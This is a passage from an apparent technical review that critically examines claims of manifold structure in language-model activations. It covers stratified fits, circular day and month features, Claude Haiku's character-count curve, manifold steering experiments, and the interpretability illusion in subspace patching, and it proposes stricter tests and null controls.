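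### Stratified fits to language models

Li and Sarwate (2025), in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, fitted a stratified structure to last-layer activations. They ran 500 texts from each of six sources, including film reviews, tweets and news, through several models, and report mainly on RoBERTa (2019), Llama-3.2-1B (2024) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (2025). Their method trains seven dictionaries of 32 directions each. The dictionaries may use 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 or 32 directions per activation, and a small network sets each dictionary's weight. They fixed the number of strata at five and counted the principal components needed for 75 percent of the variance in each stratum. The counts ranged from 5 to 15 in RoBERTa, from 2 to 16 in Llama and from 3 to 12 in the DeepSeek model.

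Li and Sarwate conclude that their results validate the claim of a stratified structure, but their method could not have rejected that claim. They set the number of strata to five, so the method would also have returned five strata for a single round cloud, though probably with somewhat different counts. They had no null hypothesis and did not compare the fit with that of a single manifold.

The choice of dictionaries offers a partial check, because low-dimensional strata should need fewer directions. However, the average number of directions and the principal-component count hardly agree. In RoBERTa, the five strata average between 19.5 and 20.7 directions, close to the 20 that equal weights on the seven dictionaries would give, although their principal-component counts differ by a factor of three. In Llama, the stratum with a count of 2 averages 18.4 directions and one with a count of 16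 averages 18.6. To turn the fit into a test, one could compare its error on new texts with that of a single dictionary, and repeat the comparison on random points with the same variances and correlations.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) fits pieces on a much larger scale, using 100 million activations per fit from two 2024 models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It covers the activations with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 Gaussian clouds, each with ten main directions of variation. Ten was a practical compromise, and because every cloud has the same number, the fit can't show whether the dimension varies. The number of clouds was also a choice, and with more clouds, a larger share of them covered narrow topics. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) assumes that activations are stratified by context, such as prose and code, and uses this assumption to interpret its measurements.

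### Whether a local manifold assumption can fail

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* adopts a weaker, local hypothesis, that a smooth manifold approximates the data within each sufficiently small semantic neighbourhood. Its theorems also require the manifold to have positive reach and bounded curvature, but the paper gives no values for the reach, the curvature bound, the neighbourhood size, the dimension or the error.

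Without these values, finite data can't contradict the assumption. A small enough neighbourhood of any token embedding contains no other token, and a single point lies on a manifold of any dimension and any reach. With unlimited data, the exact version could fail, because three rays don't form a manifold near their shared endpoint at any scale. But the approximate version allows even this case if the permitted error doesn't shrink with the neighbourhood. Every point within distance $r$ of the endpoint is also within $r$ of any line through it, so any such line is a good enough approximation once $r$ is below the permitted error.

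The paper's experiments don't test the assumption either. It uses principal component analysis on ten models to find the directions in which activations vary most, and reports that gradients (the signals used to adjust weights in training) are concentrated in those directions. For a linear layer, the gradient is a sum of products of activations and error signals, so it tends to be larger in the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not there is a manifold.

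A testable version would be that, for at least a given share of the data points, the neighbours within distance $r$ have a typical distance of at most $\varepsilon r$ from some manifold of dimension at most $d$ and reach at least $\tau$. The test can detect a singularity because the allowed error is proportional to $r$. Suppose points are spread evenly over three perpendicular rays of length $r$. Their root-mean-square distance is about $0.37r$ from the best-fitting line and $0.17r$ from the best-fitting plane. These proportions stay the same however small $r$ is. A smooth manifold of reach $10r$ stays within about $0.05r$ of its tangent plane. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $d$ at most 2, the test would accept the manifold and reject the rays. With $d=3$ it would also accept the rays, because they fit inside flat three-dimensional space.

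The limit on dimension also determines how many neighbours the test needs. Fifty neighbours span at most 49 dimensions, so they can't contradict a claim with $d=53$, the slope near GPT-2's "#" token. A few hundred neighbours could contradict it, and at that slope they would lie within a distance of about 4. With a reach of ten times that distance, the manifold would have to be almost flat across hundreds of tokens, which is hardly a local assumption.

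A stratified hypothesis needs a limit on the number of pieces too. In their proof, Curry and colleagues produce a growth curve with several slopes by gluing together a chain of half-discs, one for each slope. If every token can have its own chain, the hypothesis can fit any set of curves. If all 50,257 tokens must share 20 pieces, tokens on the same piece and far from its edges should have the same slope at small distances, which a researcher could check.

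For hidden layers, researchers can make the neighbourhoods smaller by running the model on more text. But in 53 dimensions, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100 million activations shrinks the distance to the nearest neighbours by a factor of only about 1.2.

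## Testing for a manifold behind a single concept

Most of the recent claims about manifolds in language models concern a single concept, such as the day of the week or the number of characters since the last line break. Researchers then know the concept's value for each activation, which they usually don't when they test a whole layer, so they can test more specific predictions. If a model represents the days on a loop, for example, Tuesday should lie between Monday and Wednesday. But a fitting method that uses the known values can impose a shape that the activations don't have.

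### Circles of days, months and years

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for concepts that need more than one direction to represent. They took about 25,000 features of a sparse autoencoder for layer 7 of the smallest GPT-2 and grouped them into 1,000 clusters by the angles between their directions. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's features alone and applied principal component analysis. They inspected roughly 500 clusters by eye and found circles for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. A similar search in Mistral 7B found the days and months but no other clear example.

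The order is a useful test because neither the autoencoder nor the principal component analysis uses the calendar. Seven points can go around a circle in 360 orders, if we ignore the starting point and direction, so seven unrelated vectors would fall into calendar order about once in 360 cases. This would happen somewhat more often if the researcher can choose among several planes, as Engels and colleagues did. Twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders, so chance can't plausibly explain why they appear in calendar order.

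The circle appears in the second and third principal components, while the first measures how strongly the activation expresses the concept. In all three components, the activations form something like a cone, which is not smooth at its tip, where the strength is zero. A claim that the days form a one-dimensional manifold therefore describes only the angle around the cone and leaves out strength.

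### Whether a two-dimensional feature splits into simpler ones

A two-dimensional pattern might just be two one-dimensional features plotted together. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. A feature is also reducible if, after such a split, it is a mixture of cases that never occur together, as with separate directions for different breeds of dog.

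Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so they measure how close a feature comes to each:

$$S = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c} P\Big(|v\cdot f+c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\Big).$$

The separability index $S$ uses the mutual information $I(a;b)$, the number of bits of information that one coordinate gives about the other, and is zero if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. In practice, 1,000 angles are tried, and the mutual information is estimated on a 40 by 40 grid. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of the points $f$ that fits into a thin straight band, with $\epsilon=0.1$. A high value suggests that one part of the feature is usually switched off.

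An irreducible feature needs a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$, the share of points in the best band. A round normal cloud has an $M_\epsilon$ of only 8 percent, but its $S$ is zero, so it splits into two independent features. One artificial mixture had 64 percent of its points in a single band. For the days of the week, an $S$ near zero or a band that held most of the points would have refuted the claim that they form an irreducible feature.

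The indices have no pass-fail cut-off, so Engels and colleagues ranked the clusters by $S(1-M_\epsilon)$, using averages over several planes. Out of 1,000 clusters, the one for days ranked 9th, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th. When they combined the two indices differently, the months cluster fell to 105th. They had already picked out these three clusters by eye, so the ranks mainly show that the indices agree with visual inspection. They also could not tell whether other high-scoring clusters represent concepts they failed to recognise.

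Neither index tests for a continuous curve. Suppose each day's activations all sit at a single point, and the seven points form a regular heptagon. A band can hold at most two of them, so $M_\epsilon$ is 2/7, or 29 percent, compared with 22 percent for points spread evenly around a circle. $S$ is 1.95 bits, far from zero. Seven isolated points would therefore count as an irreducible feature by both indices. The plots of the days do show clusters at seven corners with nothing between them.

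### A curve of character counts

A character count takes many more values than the day of the week, which makes a curve easier to tell from a few isolated points. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input is tokens with no character counts. The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the new breaks with high probability.

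Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95 percent of the variance, and in this six-dimensional subspace the averages formed a twisting curve that partly resembles a helix. They describe the curve as a one-dimensional manifold with the character count as its coordinate.

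The method guaranteed a dimension of 1, because taking one average per count gives a sequence of points whatever the activations look like. The six-dimensional subspace was a finding, but it is less surprising than it seems, because a random walk would give a similar result. If each average differed from the previous one by a random step, with all steps the same size and in unrelated directions, the averages would form a random walk. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the $k$-th principal component of such a walk captures about $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, so the first six capture 91 percent. Plots of these components also show smooth, twisting curves. The angles between successive steps would distinguish a random walk from a finely sampled smooth curve, since they are close to 90 degrees in the walk and small on the curve.

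The dictionary features are better evidence. In a dictionary of 10 million features, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that are each active over a range of counts. The ranges overlap and get wider as the count grows. Averages rebuilt from these ten features alone followed the curve closely, and dictionaries of other sizes contained features with similar ranges. They used the counts to select the ten features but not to train the dictionaries, so training could have failed to produce such a family.

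### What averaging by label removes

Averaging all the activations with the same label, such as the same count or the same day, makes the data look much closer to a curve than they are. Suppose the true curve is a circle of radius 1, and the rest of the text moves each activation a typical distance of 3 away from it, in random directions. The circle then accounts for 10 percent of the variance of the activations. If we average 1,000 activations per label, the typical distance falls to $3/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.095, and the circle accounts for 99 percent of the variance of the averages. A test of whether individual activations lie near the circle therefore has to use the activations from before averaging, which still have their scatter.

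Averaging can also make separate states look continuous. If a model had only ten internal states for the character count, and the probability of being in each state changed gradually as the line got longer, the average activation for each count would be a blend of neighbouring states. The 150 averages would then trace a continuous path even though no single activation lay between two states. In Haiku, two of the counting features are often active together on a single token, which is evidence against ten separate states.

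Other results from Haiku suggest that the scatter is substantial. Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the count from single activations, and the typical error was 5 characters. They also found three features that respond to the same counts, roughly 20 to 45, but depend differently on line width. Activations in this range therefore depend on line width as well as the count, and averaging over all widths hides this.

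Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured the scatter for days of the week, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They collected 49,678 web excerpts that end in the name of a day, used a third of them to find the plane of the ring, and studied the rest. A typical activation was 0.65 ring radii from its day's average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

Such scatter can occur even if the concept has a manifold, because under superposition the other concepts in the text also move each activation. Gupta and colleagues replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. This removes whatever the preceding text adds equally to all seven. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven separate clusters. This method keeps a point for every excerpt, so it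 could have revealed activations spread along the arcs between the days.

Engels and colleagues reported some evidence that the days of the week form a continuous ring. In Mistral 7B, phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift with clock times, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all of the variation with clock time (99.8 percent) lay outside the plane of the ring.

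Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps between days either. In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the ring as uncertainty increased, but stayed near the angle of one of the two days. The average activation over many evenly balanced prompts would lie between the two days, where there are few individual activations.

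Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days form seven spokes. If the spokes reached the centre, they would meet like the three rays in the earlier example and would not form a manifold. But the measured activations stop well short of the centre, so they form separate clusters rather than a singularity. The calendar order also held in a stricter check. For every ring they fitted, the shortest closed route through the seven days' average activations in the full activation space followed the calendar, which would happen by chance once in 360 cases. Gaps between the days are less surprising than gaps between colours or temperatures would be, since a week has only seven days.

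### Comparing rival shapes

A good fit to a circle is stronger evidence of a circular manifold if other shapes fit worse. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compared seven shapes in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and a set of equally distant clusters. Their prompts described three people and asked, for example, who took a bus first. They recorded activations at the dates, durations or times in the prompts and at later positions, mainly in three open models with two to three billion parameters.

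Each candidate shape specifies a distance $d_{ij}$ between any two values. For a circle, 31 December should be close to 1 January, while for a line the two should be as far apart as possible. The method learns a linear map $W$ from the activations $x_i$ to three dimensions that reproduces these distances as well as it can. It then computes the error on activations that it did not use for the fit:

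$$\text{stress} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|W(x_i-x_j)\|-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}.$$

A perfect fit has a stress of 0, and a map that sends every activation to the same point has a stress of 1. For calendar dates, the circle had the lowest stress in all three models. When the question was about the season, clusters had the lowest stress in all three.

This comparison could have shown that a line or clusters fit the dates better, so it is a stronger test than fitting a single shape. However, the three-dimensional map puts clusters at a disadvantage. Four seasons can all be equally far apart in three dimensions, at the corners of a tetrahedron, but 365 dates would need 364 dimensions. Tiblias and colleagues report similar results with more dimensions, but a fair test of clusters on dates would need hundreds.

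They accepted a winner only if it beat every other candidate by a statistically significant margin across repeated splits of the data. This shows the ranking is stable, but the splits share most of their data, so the p-values are probably too small. One of the seven candidates also has to rank first even if none describes the activations well.

The labels cause a further problem, because a linear map with enough inputs can produce almost any arrangement. The average activations for the seven days of the week usually span six dimensions, so some linear map sends them to the corners of a heptagon in any of the 360 possible orders. The same applies to the averages for 365 dates, because the activations in these models have more than 2,000 coordinates. Testing on new prompts detects fits that rely on quirks of single activations, but not an arrangement imposed on the averages, because the new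 prompts contain the same dates. The ranking is still somewhat informative, since scatter in the new prompts distorts a shape more when that shape relies on weak differences between dates.

A stricter test would hold out whole values, for example by fitting the map without any dates in March and checking whether March then falls between February and April. Shuffled labels provide another control, and there are two ways to shuffle them. If each prompt gets a random date, the labels are unrelated to the activations, and almost any real fit will do better. If dates are instead swapped consistently, so that every 3 March becomes 9 August, for example, the activations still identify the date but the calendar order is gone. Only a fit that clearly beats this second control is evidence for the order.

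### Looking for the shape in a dictionary

If a concept lies in a subspace of $k$ dimensions, about $k$ well-chosen features should be enough to rebuild it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tests this prediction first on synthetic data, where each point combines four known shapes. The features rebuilt single shapes best when the autoencoder used about four features per point.

The paper then applies the same test to layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using five types of sparse autoencoder. For each concept, it adds features one at a time, choosing the one that explains the most remaining variance. The total variance explained keeps rising well after the number of features exceeds the number of dimensions the concept seems to need, so the prediction fails.

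The failure may occur because the autoencoders spread a low-dimensional shape over too many features, or because the activations have no such shape. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* favours the first explanation, because plots of the activations show smooth curves and surfaces for concepts such as age, temperature and colour. But those activations come from sentence templates in which little except the concept changes, so they can't show whether the same shape exists in ordinary text. The paper also supports the curves with an experiment that moves activations between the averages for two values, which raises the question of what lies between those values. In a footnote, the paper calls the word "manifold" partly a convention and "partly hope", and leaves open whether real activations meet the strict definition.

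The results also cast doubt on searching for concept manifolds by clustering features with similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did. Two features that cover distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. The newer paper compared several ways of grouping nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Similarity of direction failed to separate the three concepts, but statistics of which features are active together separated them well. Nine features are a small sample, but Engels and colleagues may have missed other concepts because they clustered by direction.

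A search based on joint activity, applied to a whole dictionary, also found a new group of features that seems to represent how uncertain a scientific measurement is. So far, this is only an interpretation made after the fit. One could test it by having people rank new sentences by uncertainty and checking whether the activations follow the same order.

### Structure that is readable but unused

Even a well-tested curve may have no role in the model's computation. For example, if we average a street camera's images by hour of the day, the averages form a loop, because the light changes gradually and returns to where it started. A linear probe (a weighted sum of the pixel values) could estimate the hour, but nothing in the camera uses the hour. A language model's activations hold so much information about the text that linear probes should be able to estimate many quantities from them. Random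 projections roughly preserve distances, so the loop would show up even in a random subspace with enough dimensions.

The curves are compact and easy to find, which is weak evidence that the model uses them. Defenders of concept manifolds argue that this is what we would expect if the model used the curves, and a failure to find any structure would have counted against use. But the camera's loop is also easy to find, and circles can come from the statistics of text, for example if neighbouring months appear in similar contexts.

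Circles for days and months can be read from GPT-2's activations, but the model doesn't seem to use them. Engels and colleagues had models complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months, roughly what guessing would achieve. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143.

To check whether these two larger models use the circle, Engels and colleagues replaced an activation's position on it with that of another day or month and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new value almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They had found the circle by fitting a probe to five principal components. If all five distinguish the days, such a probe can also fit a circle with the days in scrambled order, leaving on average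 only a sixth of the variance unexplained. The result is therefore stronger evidence that those five directions matter than that the circular order does.

A second version avoids this problem by using the plane from the autoencoder clusters, which they had found without using the order of the days. In Mistral's layer 8 it worked nearly as well, with the target day's score exceeding the original answer's by an average of 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the fitted probe. However, a model that uses the circle in one task may not use it in others. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues (2026) as evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without computing with that circle.

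Experiments that damage a subspace need a baseline, because damage anywhere might affect the output. Tiblias and colleagues report that noise in the subspaces they had fitted consistently lowered accuracy, while equivalent noise in random subspaces had a negligible effect. Gurnee and colleagues compared removing the six-dimensional character-count subspace from one early layer of Haiku with removing a random subspace of the same size. A random subspace is a weak baseline, since six random dimensions out of 4,096 contain only 0.15 percent of the variance on average. Their evidence is stronger than this comparison alone, because removing the character-count subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they could also change whether the model predicted a line break by replacing the average for 42 with the average for another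 count in those six dimensions alone.

The best answer to the objection comes from the weights of Haiku's attention heads. How much a head attends to an earlier position depends on the dot product of the vectors at the two positions, after the head's weights transform them. Haiku represents the line width on a second curve, at the tokens that mark line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues found a head whose weights rotate one curve onto the other with a small offset, so the dot product is largest when the character count is slightly below the line width. The head therefore responds when a line of any width is nearly full.

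One such head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but other heads in the same layer have different offsets, and together they cover the whole range. If each quantity were represented along a single straight direction, the dot product could only multiply the two values, so it would not peak where they nearly match. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the weights of a random head from the same layer, the two curves did not line up in this way.

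## Testing a fitted manifold by intervening on the model

A curve fitted to a concept's activations also implies predictions about the model's output. If the model represents the days of the week along the curve, moving an activation along it from Monday to Thursday should change the answer to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. A path that leaves the curve should give less orderly answers. Both predictions can fail even if the curve fits the activations perfectly, because later layers may ignore differences in position along it. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* notes that the geometry of representations and that of behaviour "need not align at all".

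Engels and colleagues replaced one day's position on the circle with another's, which tests only those positions. Testing the curve also requires moving activations to points between the days.

### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave the model addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 28, a few layers before the output.

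They reduced the activations to 64 dimensions by principal component analysis and averaged them by correct answer, which gives one point per day, month, letter or age. The activation curve is a cubic spline through these averages. They put the letters and ages in their known order. They ordered the days and months by the angle of each average in the plane of the first two components, so the fit did not need their calendar order.

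They fitted a second curve to the model's behaviour. For each weekday question, they recorded the probabilities of the seven days and the total probability of all other tokens, then averaged these across questions with the same correct answer. The square roots of each averaged set of probabilities give a point on a sphere, and the behaviour curve is a spline through the seven points. It forms a loop because the model gives the neighbours of the correct day more probability than distant days.

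To steer from Thursday to Sunday, for example, they took 50 points along the activation curve, inserted each into 16 prompts and recorded the output. They did the same for 50 points on the straight line between the two averages. The energy of a path measures how far its outputs stray from the behaviour curve:

$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{50} -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i(t)}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the output at step $t$ and $q(t)$ is the closest distribution on the behaviour curve. The inner sum is their overlap, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no outcome in common.

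They also worked in reverse. Starting from a path along the behaviour curve, they searched for activations that produce those outputs, and measured with $R^2$ how closely the activations they found follow the activation curve. A third comparison is the correlation between distances in the two spaces. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the activation curve (or, in the last column, for the path found by the reverse search) and the second is for the straight line:

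| Task | Correlation with distances along the behaviour curve | Energy | $R^2$ in the reverse search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99, 0.89 | 0.34, 0.93 | 0.77, 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89, 0.53 | 0.36, 1.09 | 0.75, 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999, 0.71 | 2.42, 6.95 | 0.78, 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999, 0.36 | 5.21, 13.49 | 0.47, 0.24 |

The curve had lower energy than the straight line in every comparison, by a factor of 2.8 on average. Probability moved smoothly from each value to the next along the curve, but jumped between values that are not neighbours along the straight line. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens together had more probability than any single value.

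The energies are easier to interpret when converted to overlaps. For weekdays, the typical overlap with the behaviour curve was 99.3 percent along the activation curve and 98.2 percent along the straight line, so even the straight line gave fairly natural outputs on average. For ages, the overlap was 90 percent along the activation curve and 76 percent along the straight line.

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the method to surfaces. They assigned an arbitrary word to each point of a 5 by 5 grid and gave the model the words visited by a long random walk on the grid, from which it could learn the layout. They then fitted a surface to the activations using the known grid coordinates. Moving the activations along one coordinate of the surface changed the model's predicted grid position along that coordinate and had little effect on the other coordinate.

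They also found a second dimension in the weekdays. When they grouped the questions for the larger Llama 3.1 70B by how many days the model had to add, the averages formed a stack of rings, so a single weekday ring combines several. The model's answers were less certain when it had to add more days.

### Which results could have refuted the curve

The experiment could have turned out differently. If later layers did not use the activation curve, moving along it would not have changed the answers. If the activations between two days had no sensible effect, the model would have output unrelated tokens there, and the curve might have scored no better than the straight line.

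However, the same results could occur without a manifold. The spline passes exactly through the average activation for each day. At the average for Tuesday, the intervention inserts a typical activation for the answer "Tuesday" shortly before the output, so the model should answer "Tuesday". Any path from Monday to Thursday that passes through the averages for Tuesday and then Wednesday will make the model answer with the days in order.

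Suppose a model stored each of the 91 ages as a separate direction perpendicular to all the others, so that 41 is no more similar to 42 than to 90. A spline through these directions in order of age would still steer the model through the ages in order. Each step along it would be about the same length, so distances along the activation curve and the behaviour curve would both be proportional to the difference in age, and their correlation would be close to 1. Straight-line distances between ages would all be equal. A straight path from 36 to 91 would jump from one answer to the other, and halfway along it the output would be an even mixture of the two, which overlaps with the behaviour curve by only about 71 percent. This model would therefore reproduce the curve's advantage over straight lines in both distance and energy, although its ages don't form a manifold in any useful sense.

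The correlations of 0.999 for letters and ages are therefore high in large part because the researchers supplied the order. The straight-line correlations are more informative because they use no curve fitted to the activations. The correlation of 0.89 for weekdays shows that days close together in the week have similar activations, which would not be true if the days were represented by perpendicular directions.

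The reverse search was a harder test. It started from the straight line and used none of the averages between the endpoints. It could adjust 32 coordinates, but the output for weekdays has only seven free probabilities, so many different activations could have produced the desired outputs. The search still ended closer to the activation curve than the straight line was in all four tasks.

Two choices made agreement more likely. The $R^2$ covers only the directions that contain 99 percent of the activation curve's variance, so a path could leave the curve in any other direction without lowering the $R^2$. For months, letters and ages, the search also penalised activations whose length differed from the length expected from the endpoints. Wurgaft and colleagues added this penalty to keep the search out of a "high-norm shortcut basin", which suggests that activations far from the curve can produce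 the same behaviour.

### Rival curves through the same averages

A straight line from Monday to Thursday is a weak baseline for the spline because it misses the days in between. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the line's midpoint is 0.78 from the circle. A better baseline would join each day to the next with a straight segment. The resulting heptagon is never more than 0.10 from the circle, but it has a corner at every day. If steering along the heptagon worked as well as steering along the spline, the experiment would support an ordered set of seven points but not a smooth curve.

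*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses straight segments of this kind to steer through concepts such as temperature and colour, so its results can't depend on a smooth curve through the averages.

The weekday experiment already contains the comparison. Wurgaft and colleagues steered between all 42 ordered pairs of days, 14 of which are neighbours. For neighbours, the straight line is one side of the heptagon. The reported energies are averaged over all 42 pairs, but separate figures for the 14 would show whether the bend between two days matters. Ages are less useful because a path from 36 to 91 passes 54 other averages in 50 steps, so hardly any step is far from an average.

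Another useful comparison would be a spline that passes through the days in a scrambled order. Energy alone might not reveal the scrambling, because the formula uses the nearest point on the behaviour curve and ignores the order in which a path reaches those points. A researcher would also have to record the sequence of answers.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, compared the spline with the straight line on the same four tasks, using the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They confined both paths to 64 components and found little difference (their energies are on another scale, and lower is again better):

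| Task | Straight line | Spline | Path learned from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 |

The tie on weekdays is weak evidence about the shape of the curve, because both paths mostly failed to steer the model. A day was the most likely token at only 4 to 5 percent of the steps. On months and ages, both paths always ended at the correct value, though that value had a probability of only 13 to 14 percent. For both, the spline did slightly worse than the straight line.

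Differences in the prompts may explain why the spline worked for Wurgaft and colleagues but not for Oozeer and colleagues. Wurgaft and colleagues used 49 weekday questions. The activations of 49 prompts span at most 48 dimensions around their mean, so 64 components capture all the differences between them. Inserting a point from the curve therefore replaces everything that distinguishes one question from another. Oozeer and colleagues worded each question in 21 ways, which gave 1,029 prompts. The 64 components probably missed some of the variation among these prompts. The intervention left that part unchanged, and it may have continued to favour each prompt's original answer.

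The same calculation shows where a flaw in the first study could matter. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation when they steered along the straight line, but only the 64 components when they steered along the curve. The two procedures should be equivalent for the 49 weekday questions and 48 letter questions, but they differ for the 909 age questions, so some of the curve's advantage there may come from the difference in procedure.

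Oozeer and colleagues found the third path in the table without using the order of the averages. They trained a small network to map activations so that distances between the mapped points match the differences in output, then looked for the shortest path according to this map. This path gave far more natural outputs than the spline on weekdays and months, but less natural ones on letters and ages. They acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, because this path replaced the whole activation while the other two replaced 64 components. They claim only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful for steering, not that a true smooth manifold exists.

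### The position of a car

The test is simpler in Goodfire's toy network for a car in a valley, because the car's position varies continuously and the output is a picture. The network receives an image and an action (accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing), and its encoder compresses each image to a vector of 64 numbers. Wurgaft and colleagues recorded these vectors in 100 simulated runs, divided the track into 100 intervals, averaged the vectors in each interval and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

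The curve almost closes into a loop, because images of the car at the left wall and near the goal have similar vectors. The researchers then steered in 20 steps from a position near the bottom of the valley to one near the goal. Steering along the curve made the car climb smoothly, but steering along the straight line made it blur and then jump to the end position.

The curve could have failed this test, since the images along it could have been garbled too. The result is also better evidence for a curve than the weekday experiment, because each interval covers only 1 percent of the track, and at that spacing a chain of averages is nearly the same as a smooth curve. But the curve omits the car's velocity, which a linear probe could also estimate from the vectors ($R^2$ about 0.90). Vectors for the same position therefore vary with velocity, and the curve passes through their average.

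The numerical results for the car are not evidence about the network's behaviour, although they look even stronger. The correlation of distances was 0.996 along the curve and 0.06 for straight lines. In the reverse search, the average distance from the curve was 0.29, against 2.22 for the straight line. Here, Wurgaft and colleagues computed a probability for each position from the distance between the vector and that position's point on the activation curve, not from the predicted images. The numbers would therefore be the same if the rest of the network did not use the encoder's output. Measuring the car's position in the predicted images would avoid this problem.

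### Success through an unused pathway

An intervention can also change the output in exactly the intended way without using the model's normal mechanism. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for subspace patching, which replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another prompt. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

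$$h_B' = h_B + \big((h_A-h_B)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

Their smallest example is a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third minus twice the second. Because the second is always zero, the output always equals the third, which is $x$. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call its direction disconnected. The second could affect the output but never changes, so they call its direction dormant.

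The next patch is along $v=(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the disconnected and dormant directions. For the input 3, the hidden numbers are $(3,0,3)$. Patching from the input 5 changes them to $(4,-1,3)$, and the output becomes $3+2=5$. This is the correct output for the input 5, even though the third number, which normally carries the input, has not changed. The two inputs differ along the disconnected direction, and patching along $v$ uses that difference to activate the dormant direction.

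Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". It uses the order in which the names appeared to do this. The researchers searched for a direction that carries this information. One search used the hidden activation of layer 8's feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. This activation has 3,072 numbers but the layer's output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the output.

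Patching the best direction in the feed-forward part's hidden activation reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent. With the disconnected part of the direction removed, the reduction was only 13.5 percent. Patching the entire hidden activation increased the preference by 8 percent. If the direction carried the information, removing the disconnected part should have weakened the effect only slightly, and patching the entire activation should have worked about as well as patching the direction alone. Searching again after giving the feed-forward part random weights also produced a direction with a stronger effect, so a successful search does not show that a layer has learned anything relevant.

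A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching it reduced the model's preference by 140.7 percent, which reversed the preference. The reduction was 127.5 percent after removing the part of the direction that the relevant later attention heads ignore, and 123.6 percent when patching the whole residual stream. Makelov and colleagues also looked at which earlier parts of the model write to this direction, and found that only the attention heads previously linked to name order wrote different values for the two orders. They recommend intervening in the residual stream because what earlier layers have computed at a position has to pass through it, which leaves little room for a dormant pathway.

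The illusion can occur in subspaces of any dimension, including the 64-dimensional ones used for manifold steering. Intervening in the residual stream, as the language model experiments do, reduces the risk. For weekdays and letters, the subspace also contains all the differences between the prompts' activations, so steering to an average inserts a complete typical activation rather than a mixture of two activations.

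The reverse search is more open to the objection that its activations may never occur in normal use. Like the search in GPT-2, it optimises activations for the desired output. It changes only the first 32 components and leaves the rest at their values in a prompt whose answer is the starting value.

### Steering across a gap

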